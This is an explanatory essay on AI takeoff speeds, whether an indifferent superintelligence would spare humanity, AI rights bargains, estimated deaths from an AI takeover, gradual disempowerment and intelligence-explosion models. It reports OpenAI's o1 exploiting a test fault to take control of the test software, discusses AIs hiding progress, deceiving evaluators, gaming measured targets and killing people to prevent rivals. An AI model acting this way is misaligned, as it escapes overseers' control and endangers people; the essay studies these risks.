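Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though growth still looks normal after the first year and the economy is doubling annually four years later. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would grow by less than 70% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

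*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

### How often technologies have jumped

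Christiano's argument relies partly on history, and Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts spent years looking for technologies that had jumped ahead of their earlier trend. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a reward and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. They then investigated those for which they could find data. Because they were looking for jumps, their results are better read as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are than as an average.

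They measured each jump in years. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years early. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a hundred years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump surprising.

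AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them made at least ten years' progress at once at some point, and 15 made at least a century's. Twelve made large jumps away from a clear trend, and ten events produced all of these jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

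Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. They used newly discovered physics, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. The jump was in power for a given weight, but nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper.

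The 1919 jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings had a different cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this had no effect on the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, they crossed at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump would have surprised anyone watching only the record, but it was foreseeable from the increasing range of aeroplanes.

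How far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of its time depends heavily on the choice of trend. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a size that steady growth would have taken some 400 more years to reach. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if all ships followed that curve, it was only 11 to 13 years early. It was also a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

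The study included two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and neither jumped by even ten years. The network that set off the modern AI boom in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition. Still, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought. On average, they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. They also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace wanted this pattern checked before anyone relied on it. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

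These results support Christiano's view of what usually happens, but there are too many exceptions to settle how AI will progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes most exceptions to one of two conditions. Sometimes few people are working on a problem, as when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row. In other cases, such as the nuclear chain reaction, a half-finished version does nothing useful. The Wright brothers are a poor comparison for AI, because far too many people now work on it. The comparison with the chain reaction is harder to dismiss, because human intelligence seems to have appeared rather suddenly.

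### Chimpanzees and humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the gap between chimpanzees and humans as evidence for sudden change in 2008, and Christiano considered it the best argument against his own view. According to the 2022 account, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics, guns and spaceships rather than just a cleverer ape.

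The account also compares the timescales of evolution and AI. The roughly seven million years since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees are 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. The figure isn't a serious forecast, and the account itself calls the comparison forced. But an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities probably couldn't double the world economy, so a developer who took AI from that level to human intelligence in a year would fail Christiano's test.

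Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology. Survival and reproduction depend very little on science, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better scientists could go unused for millions of years. In this account, evolution was like a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company finally hires salespeople, its sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI developers, by contrast, care about usefulness from the beginning and test for it constantly, so they should find such improvements early, while their systems are still weak.

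Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also build reactors. He concluded that a fairly small change in design can make a mind vastly more general, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

Christiano explains why the human case was abrupt, but his explanation can't rule out an abrupt step in AI. Yudkowsky shows that such a step is possible, but not that developers will miss every intermediate version. In 2021 he doubted that anyone could describe an AI general enough to transform the economy but unable to improve itself explosively. Today's models come closer to that description than he seems to have expected. They have proved famous theorems and write most of the code at the companies that build them, yet according to Newsroom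 America they did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Several years of useful but uneven AI are what one would expect if Christiano is right, but they don't show that the remaining steps will be small.

### Why a smooth trend might give no warning

Yudkowsky wrote a long reply to Christiano's essay in the autumn of 2021, and the two then argued by online chat. Much of Yudkowsky's case was that AI can improve gradually by some measure and still affect the world suddenly.

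In an illustration from the 2022 account, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper. When it rises from 66 to 200, everything changes, though the rate of improvement is the same. Having most of the ingredients of a technology may likewise bring almost none of its effect. Yudkowsky, whose own examples came from business, pointed out that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

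He also thought economic growth was a poor warning sign. Regulators would hold back self-driving cars and new medicines, so the economy might keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence that ignored regulators killed everyone. An AI could also hide its progress, and would have a reason to if it expected to need another year of improvement before it could defeat humanity.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about self-improvement. Christiano argued that before an AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference in the quality of the material determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations, but at 1.001 they grow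 to about 22 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the speed of an explosion also depends on the length of each generation. A generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a new AI model has so far taken months to develop. If each new model improved on the last by only 0.1%, developers would have plenty of time to notice crossing the threshold. Yudkowsky's example is much more convincing if an AI can produce its successor within hours. Christiano expected AI to become the main source of progress once it contributed about as much as people did, and he guessed that its contribution would then take about a year to double.

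World output still grows by about 3% a year, as Yudkowsky expected. This makes Christiano's test harder to pass if superintelligence is near. If an AI capable of doubling the economy within a year arrived in 2028 and people used it immediately, a four-year doubling could hardly have finished by then, even if AI had improved gradually. The test was meant to measure how much warning people would get, but its result also depends on how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI.

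### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on, but settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the probability each gave that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, which was 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky.

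Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system for formal proofs, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

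The deadline caused some confusion because both men had at one point spoken of the end of 2025 rather than the contest that July. On the public prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the question by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market later resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky deserves some credit for giving the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. If this were the only evidence and both men had thought carefully about their numbers, someone who had trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. But Christiano warned that neither of them had thought carefully about the numbers. Both also thought a gold medal unlikely, whereas one commenter had put the chance at 30%.

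Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said the contest would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in heavily funded fields, because few people had invested in automated proofs and there was no trend to extrapolate. The result is better evidence that powerful AI may arrive early than that it will arrive suddenly. Going from four problems to a gold medal in a year is fast, but the earlier system's result was a clear warning.

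### Steady growth in task length

METR, a testing organisation, has a better record of general progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI and calculates the AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can manage, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

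In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that it had doubled about every three and a half months among models released since 2024, a roughly tenfold increase each year. It forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding one form of training so quickly.

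In November 2026, METR released an update with longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the horizon grew roughly seventeenfold in about fifteen months.

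This looks much more like Christiano's picture than a sudden jump. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could do some tasks no public model had managed before, but still judged it a roughly normal step along the trend. The trend did steepen around 2024, however, and a forecast that extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated the models of 2026. The longest horizons are also uncertain, because METR warned in May that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

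### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

The graph looks very different for ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

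The two records are compatible because a percentage score can leap while the ability behind it improves steadily. As an invented example, suppose a puzzle takes 20 correct steps in a row, and an AI's chance of a mistake at each step halves every two months. The AI's score on such puzzles would make a similar leap.

| Month | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
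| March | 20% | 1% |
| May | 10% | 12% |
| July | 5% | 36% |
| September | 2.5% | 60% |
| November | 1.25% | 78% |

Many leaps of this kind don't show up in METR's series because it combines more than a hundred tasks of very different lengths. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Individual tasks can therefore go from impossible to routine quite quickly, but the average rises steadily because they do so at different times.

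Effort probably explains part of the leap too. Christiano said in 2021 that people can improve something faster if nobody has yet spent much money on it, and a newly published test gives developers an obvious target. The setup can also matter a lot, as Astra's two scores differed by 30 points, although 70% on the standard setup is still a very large gain. Grace found a similar pattern in older technologies, where particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, had jumped far more often than other measures of progress.

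Christiano can therefore be right about AI's general progress while Yudkowsky is right about what people experience when a particular ability arrives. That matters for any ability that is dangerous by itself, such as designing a virus or deceiving an evaluator. In the invented example, a government that planned to act once the AI solved 10% of the puzzles would start in May. If it then needed four months to pass a law, the AI would be solving 60% of the puzzles by the time it passed.

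## 2019 to 2026: whether an indifferent superintelligence would leave people alone

A superintelligence with no interest in people could leave them alone and take what it needs from elsewhere, or it could run the world they depend on without regard for them.

People who expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone give several reasons. The simplest is that the Earth is tiny compared with everything else a superintelligence could use.

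### What the Earth's sunlight is worth

The largest power source that writers on the subject usually discuss is a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures all its light. Its builder could leave a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth, and the cost is easy to calculate. Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions, so at the Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with an area of π*r*². The radius is about 6.4 million metres and the distance about 150 billion, so the Earth's share is

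π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*r* ÷ 2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ ÷ 3.0 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The AI would lose as much energy through the gap as it would by switching off the whole sphere for one second every 70 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts this figure but not the conclusion. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he notes that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but he does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He would spend it on something he wanted, and whether he wanted it would matter far more than the size of his fortune. Yudkowsky was answering supporters of faster AI development, who had argued that the solar system is large enough for an AI to leave people alone even if it cared nothing about them. His reply defeats that argument, because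 an AI that always prefers more energy to less will close the gap unless something in its goals favours leaving it open.

An AI might instead be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve hard problems also tends to make it persistent. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and steal a secret, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a second fault that gave it control of the test software, and restarted the program with a command that printed the secret. Even if most superintelligences were easily satisfied, a single ambitious one could take all the sunlight unless the others stopped it.

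An AI that left the solar system would give up by far the best nearby supply of matter. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the next star is 4.25 light-years away. The AI could also stay here while sending copies of itself to other stars. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes a similar point about asteroids. An indifferent AI does not have to choose between mining asteroids and burning forests for fuel. It will do both if each yields more energy than it takes to collect. Even an AI that never touched a living thing would freeze the Earth by enclosing the Sun.

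Soares also thinks an AI would kill people to prevent them from building a rival, since that would be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with a human body. This weakens the security argument considerably, but guarding people would still take some resources, so an AI would need a reason to do it.

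### Whether it might care slightly

Paul Christiano argued in a reply to Soares that even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough for an AI to spare people. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, because the AI would have to limit industrial growth that would otherwise ruin the climate. He thought keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year.

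Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount. Let *c* be the fraction of its resources that human survival would cost, and *w* the value it places on human survival, as a fraction of the value of all its resources. It spares people if

*w* > *c*

If *c* is a billionth, a *w* of a millionth is a thousand times larger than necessary, and a *w* of a trillionth is a thousand times too small. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether *w* would be practically zero.

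Christiano thinks it could easily be larger. A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100, and he believes humanity would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. Minds with many messy preferences tend to care a little about many things. An AI has also interacted with the civilisation that built it, so it has more opportunity to form a preference about people than about most things. He acknowledges that the preference might be hostile, and even a slight dislike of people could matter as much as a slight liking.

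Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would acquire preferences from everything it reads about, and argue that even a slight preference would probably be for the wrong thing. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold society to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. It might also alter people to suit its other preferences, much as humans who love nature might still remove its parasites.

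These examples are good evidence that an AI that cared slightly about people would not guarantee them a good future, but weaker evidence that everyone would die. Most people strongly want to stay alive, and an AI that gave any weight to their wishes could easily find this out. But it might keep them in a small reserve, in conditions close to those of Max Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, rather than leave them alone.

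### What people could sell

An AI that felt no kindness might still profit from trading with people, under the law of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour either designing chips or repairing machines.

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is ten times as good at repairs as the person, but it could produce 100 chip designs in the time each repair takes. It gains if a person will do the repair in exchange for fewer than 100 designs, and the person gains from receiving more than one. At 50 designs per repair, the AI saves 50 designs each time, and the person gets 50 times as many as they would by designing chips.

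The same numbers limit the wage. The AI will never pay more than 100 designs for a repair, so someone who does ten repairs a day can earn at most 1,000 designs a day. Suppose the land that grows this person's food could hold solar panels that power another 1,500 designs a day. The AI can then outbid the person for the land. Both sides would still gain from each repair, but the person could not afford to eat. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, comparative advantage shows which tasks each party should do to maximise output, but the resulting wage may not buy what people need.

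The prospect of trade also does not protect anyone from theft. Even at the lowest possible wage, hiring the person saves the AI only 990 designs a day, while taking the land brings in 1,500. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, someone who already has reliable protection can expect an AI to trade, but the prospect of trade does not make anyone more secure.

Much depends on which resources the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it may pay people generously to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live. But if the shortage is of energy, people's food and heating compete with its calculations, and it has a strong incentive to seize the power stations and let people starve. A more capable AI could ease that shortage, for instance by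 inventing a working fusion reactor. The economist Noah Smith expects people to keep well-paid jobs alongside superhuman AI, but according to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he also accepts that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to the comparison with horses, which lost their work to engines even though they must have had a comparative advantage in something. He had agreed in an earlier post, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat. He expects people to fare better than horses because they are far from perfect substitutes for AI, and because they will own the AIs and spend the profits on things other people make. This forecast is reasonable if people remain in charge, but it offers little comfort if a superintelligence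 owns itself.

### Laws and bargains

Trade needs protection from theft, and Robin Hanson hopes law can provide it. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he thinks it would be far easier and safer to enforce contracts under which older generations pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties than to prove that an AI and all its successors will always have good values. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, by a partly persuaded sceptic, begins by arguing that an AI would take someone's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Laws can raise the cost of stealing if someone powerful enforces them.

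In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to enforce laws only among themselves, just as nobody refuses to do business with a farmer because he takes eggs from his hens. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly design a new AI that they all trust, and people could do neither. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture announced by the University of Oxford, adds that people need rules partly because they forget things, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limitations have less reason to value law.

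The comparison with hens assumes that people have already lost nearly all their power. Salib and Goldstein are more interested in the period before that, when an AI could do great harm but might lose a war. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They represent the present situation, in which AIs have no rights, with invented payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
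|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each receives 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. "Attacking" an AI can mean just switching it off or retraining it. Contracts offer an alternative in which people might, for example, trade computing time for a vaccine, with each side gaining 3 units. After 1,667 such exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

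This result depends on the AI's patience. Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of the calculation and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if the AI is too impatient, no number of exchanges outweighs the gain from attacking. If it values each exchange 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking remains the better choice. The same is true for any discount above 0.06% per exchange, or about 20% a year with one exchange a day.

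Patient players also need to trust each other, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help by showing that people intended to cooperate. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, since that could quickly upset the balance of power. They accept that rights would be useless with an AI so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing. If an AI had a one-in-a-million chance of losing a war, its expected loss from fighting would still be about 2,000 times the value of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But it could cooperate until its chance of losing had become much smaller.

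Supporters of such bargains also argue that AIs with property would have something to lose. According to *The case for AI property rights*, an AI that wanted paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy some, whereas a revolution would threaten its savings. Wiblin, who interviewed the philosopher Will MacAskill, reports that MacAskill would pay AIs and also train them to be very averse to risk. Suppose an AI can count on 1% of the world's resources if it obeys the law. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, it will try to seize everything whenever its chance of success exceeds 1%. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, the chance must exceed 10%. Cautious AIs would therefore settle for less, but developers would first have to make them cautious and check that they had succeeded, which is a smaller and perhaps easier version of the alignment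 problem.

### How many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combined several of these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumed that misaligned AIs had already seized effectively all power and had not gained it through bargains that they mostly kept. In that case, he expected about 50% of people to die on average and put the chance of extinction at about 25%. He described the piece as rough notes on a very speculative subject.

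| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | How many people die |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry destroys the conditions for life | 15% | About 30% on average |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% on average, under the same condition |
| The AIs want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |

Together, these causes account for his 25% estimate of the chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the average.

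Greenblatt agrees that completely indifferent AIs with total power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs with that much power would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly themselves or because they expected others who cared, such as aliens they met later, to compensate them. He sees a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, might be racing one another, or might never get round to such a minor goal. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient.

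The result depends heavily on the 85% figure. One reader of the notes would put it no higher than 10 to 15%. If it were 10%, the chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient would fall from about 70% to 8%. There is no good way to measure this motivation in advance. Today's models usually behave considerately, but companies train them to, and they have never had the option of covering the Earth with factories.

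Deaths during the takeover depend more on how strong the AIs are. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A single dominant AI would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but an AI with an equally strong rival could lose most of its share. Having many AIs might therefore make people less safe.

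Survivors might lose the world they knew. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a small motivation to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as computer programs. He counts scanning as death only for people who would object to it after careful thought.

Yudkowsky and Soares think survival is possible but extremely unlikely. *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two central reasons. Whatever an AI wanted to achieve, it could nearly always find a better means than keeping people around, and it would probably not care about them even slightly. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title of their book to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but drinking the poison would still be a mistake. Greenblatt would probably agree that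 it would be a mistake. He thinks people should act much the same now whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because humanity would lose control of its future in either case.

### A world that stops needing people

People could also lose control without a takeover. Christiano's March 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways this might happen. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure, which is often different from what they want.

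Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which residents report 800, and tells an AI to reduce the reported number. Better street lighting might reduce it to 700. A slow and confusing reporting procedure might reduce it to 300. An AI that tries thousands of methods will find the second one, even if it has no wish to deceive anybody. Companies can similarly pursue profit by manipulating customers, and advisers can please investors by persuading them that their money has done good. At first people notice and change the rules. But they rely increasingly on AI to assess how well the new rules work, and manipulation improves through trial and error while human judgement does not. Christiano thought people might gradually lose any real influence over society while the official figures kept improving.

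In his second scenario, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well because this brings them more responsibility. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis causes many of them to fail or turn against people at once, and society depends on them too heavily to recover. Christiano called the first outcome "going out with a whimper" and the second "going out with a bang."

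In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI sought power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them going. Laws and elections help, but so does the ability of workers to leave, taxpayers to refuse to pay and soldiers to disobey. AI could remove the need for people in economies, states and cultures.

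A company that keeps human staff after AI becomes cheaper will lose business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want. A manufacturer that ignores households will probably fail if they buy 60% of everything, but it can prosper by making chips and cooling equipment if households buy only 2% and AI-run companies buy nearly all the rest.

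The state changes in a similar way. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on what people earn and buy would soon have to negotiate if workers held a general strike. If 95% came from taxes on AI companies instead, it could wait for the strikers to give up. Governments that rely on oil revenue often have less need to listen to their citizens for the same reason, though they still need people to run the police and the army. A government with AI officials and robot soldiers would not need those people either.

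Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas, so a way of life that ruined its followers had difficulty spreading. If AI writes most books, news and films and is many people's closest companion, ideas can spread because they suit the systems that distribute them. People might come to see their loss of influence as normal, or even as progress.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Rich AI companies can lobby against restrictions, and governments may fear falling behind rivals that impose none. Amadori and colleagues warn that superintelligent systems could become so embedded in infrastructure that people would hesitate to shut them down, or be unable to. In the end, people might still vote and own property but be unable to change anything important. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could even end in human extinction if the economy eventually used resources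 that people need to survive.

An important objection is that AIs that really served their users would warn them. People could ask for a plan to keep control, and the AIs might be much better than human diplomats at negotiating it. This would help a great deal, but it wouldn't remove competition. An AI could tell a chief executive that automation will eventually leave everyone powerless, and also that the company will go bankrupt next year unless it automates. Governments would have to agree on limits while they still depended on their citizens.

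Another objection is that people can keep power without working. Retired people already live on pensions and investments, and politicians take their votes seriously. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a country's money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, and its pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves. No country has tested whether votes and property rights last when the state needs almost nobody. People might also benefit so much from cheap goods and better medicine that they would willingly accept less influence. Some would not consider that a catastrophe as long as those benefits continued.

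None of this requires a sudden takeoff, or even a superintelligence at the start. If AI replaced 3% of the remaining human jobs each year, half would be gone after about 23 years, and no year would look like an emergency. People have more time to respond to a slow takeoff, but companies and governments can also become more dependent on AI in that time.

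## 2020 to 2026: mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

How much time people would have to respond depends partly on whether AI can speed up AI research faster than the easy improvements run out. In the simple version of Ray Solomonoff's 1985 calculation, every doubling of computing speed takes the same amount of research as the last, and the result is an explosion. In most fields, though, each successive improvement has taken more research than the last.

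In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of how much progress a given amount of research produces. A main example was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher, reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the industry kept this up from 1971 to 2014 while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold, halving about every ten years. Companies made up for the decline with enormous increases in staff and spending. Research productivity also fell in medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish live deeper and are harder to fool.

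AI research may differ from fields such as drug discovery because a better AI can be used to do more AI research. Recent models therefore compare how quickly AI enlarges the research workforce with how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### The growth equation

Most of these models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

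d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

In the AI version, the symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work of a given quality it gets out of a chip, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* improves.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they are only 52% faster, because some of them make the same discoveries or get in one another's way.
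- β allows for exhausted ideas. If β is 0.4, the same researchers improve *A* at a 24% lower percentage rate each time *A* doubles.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *L* equals *C* × *A*, where *C* is the compute that runs the AI researchers. If *C* stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to

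*A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

This rises as *A* rises if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write the condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β, the "returns to research", is the number of times *A* doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, one doubling of effort produces one and a half doublings of efficiency. The AI workforce grows by the same amount, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

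Ord defines *r* differently, as the exponent 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 under either definition, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the usual *r* is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2.

With the same numbers, each doubling of *A* also doubles the AI workforce, which raises the pace of progress by 52%, but new ideas then become harder to find, which lowers it by 24%. The pace ends up about 15% higher, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. After roughly 17 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and all 17 together have taken about seven times as long as the first. The table compares this explosion with two other cases, assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

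| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Time for each new doubling | 13% less than the last | The same | 15% more than the last |
| Pace after 17 doublings | About ten times the original | Unchanged | About a tenth of the original |
| Time for all 17 | 3.5 years | 8.5 years | 32 years |

Efficiency improves about 131,000-fold in every column. Even in the last one AI keeps getting better, but nobody would call it an explosion.

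### Attempts to measure *r*

The researcher Tom Davidson built an early model of takeoff in 2023. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, the model included hardware research, growing investment in chips and the period in which AI can do only part of the work. Many later models are narrower. Researchers use them to study whether better algorithms, data and code could produce an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, which would be a software intelligence explosion. This route could be the fastest because a company can use improved software almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

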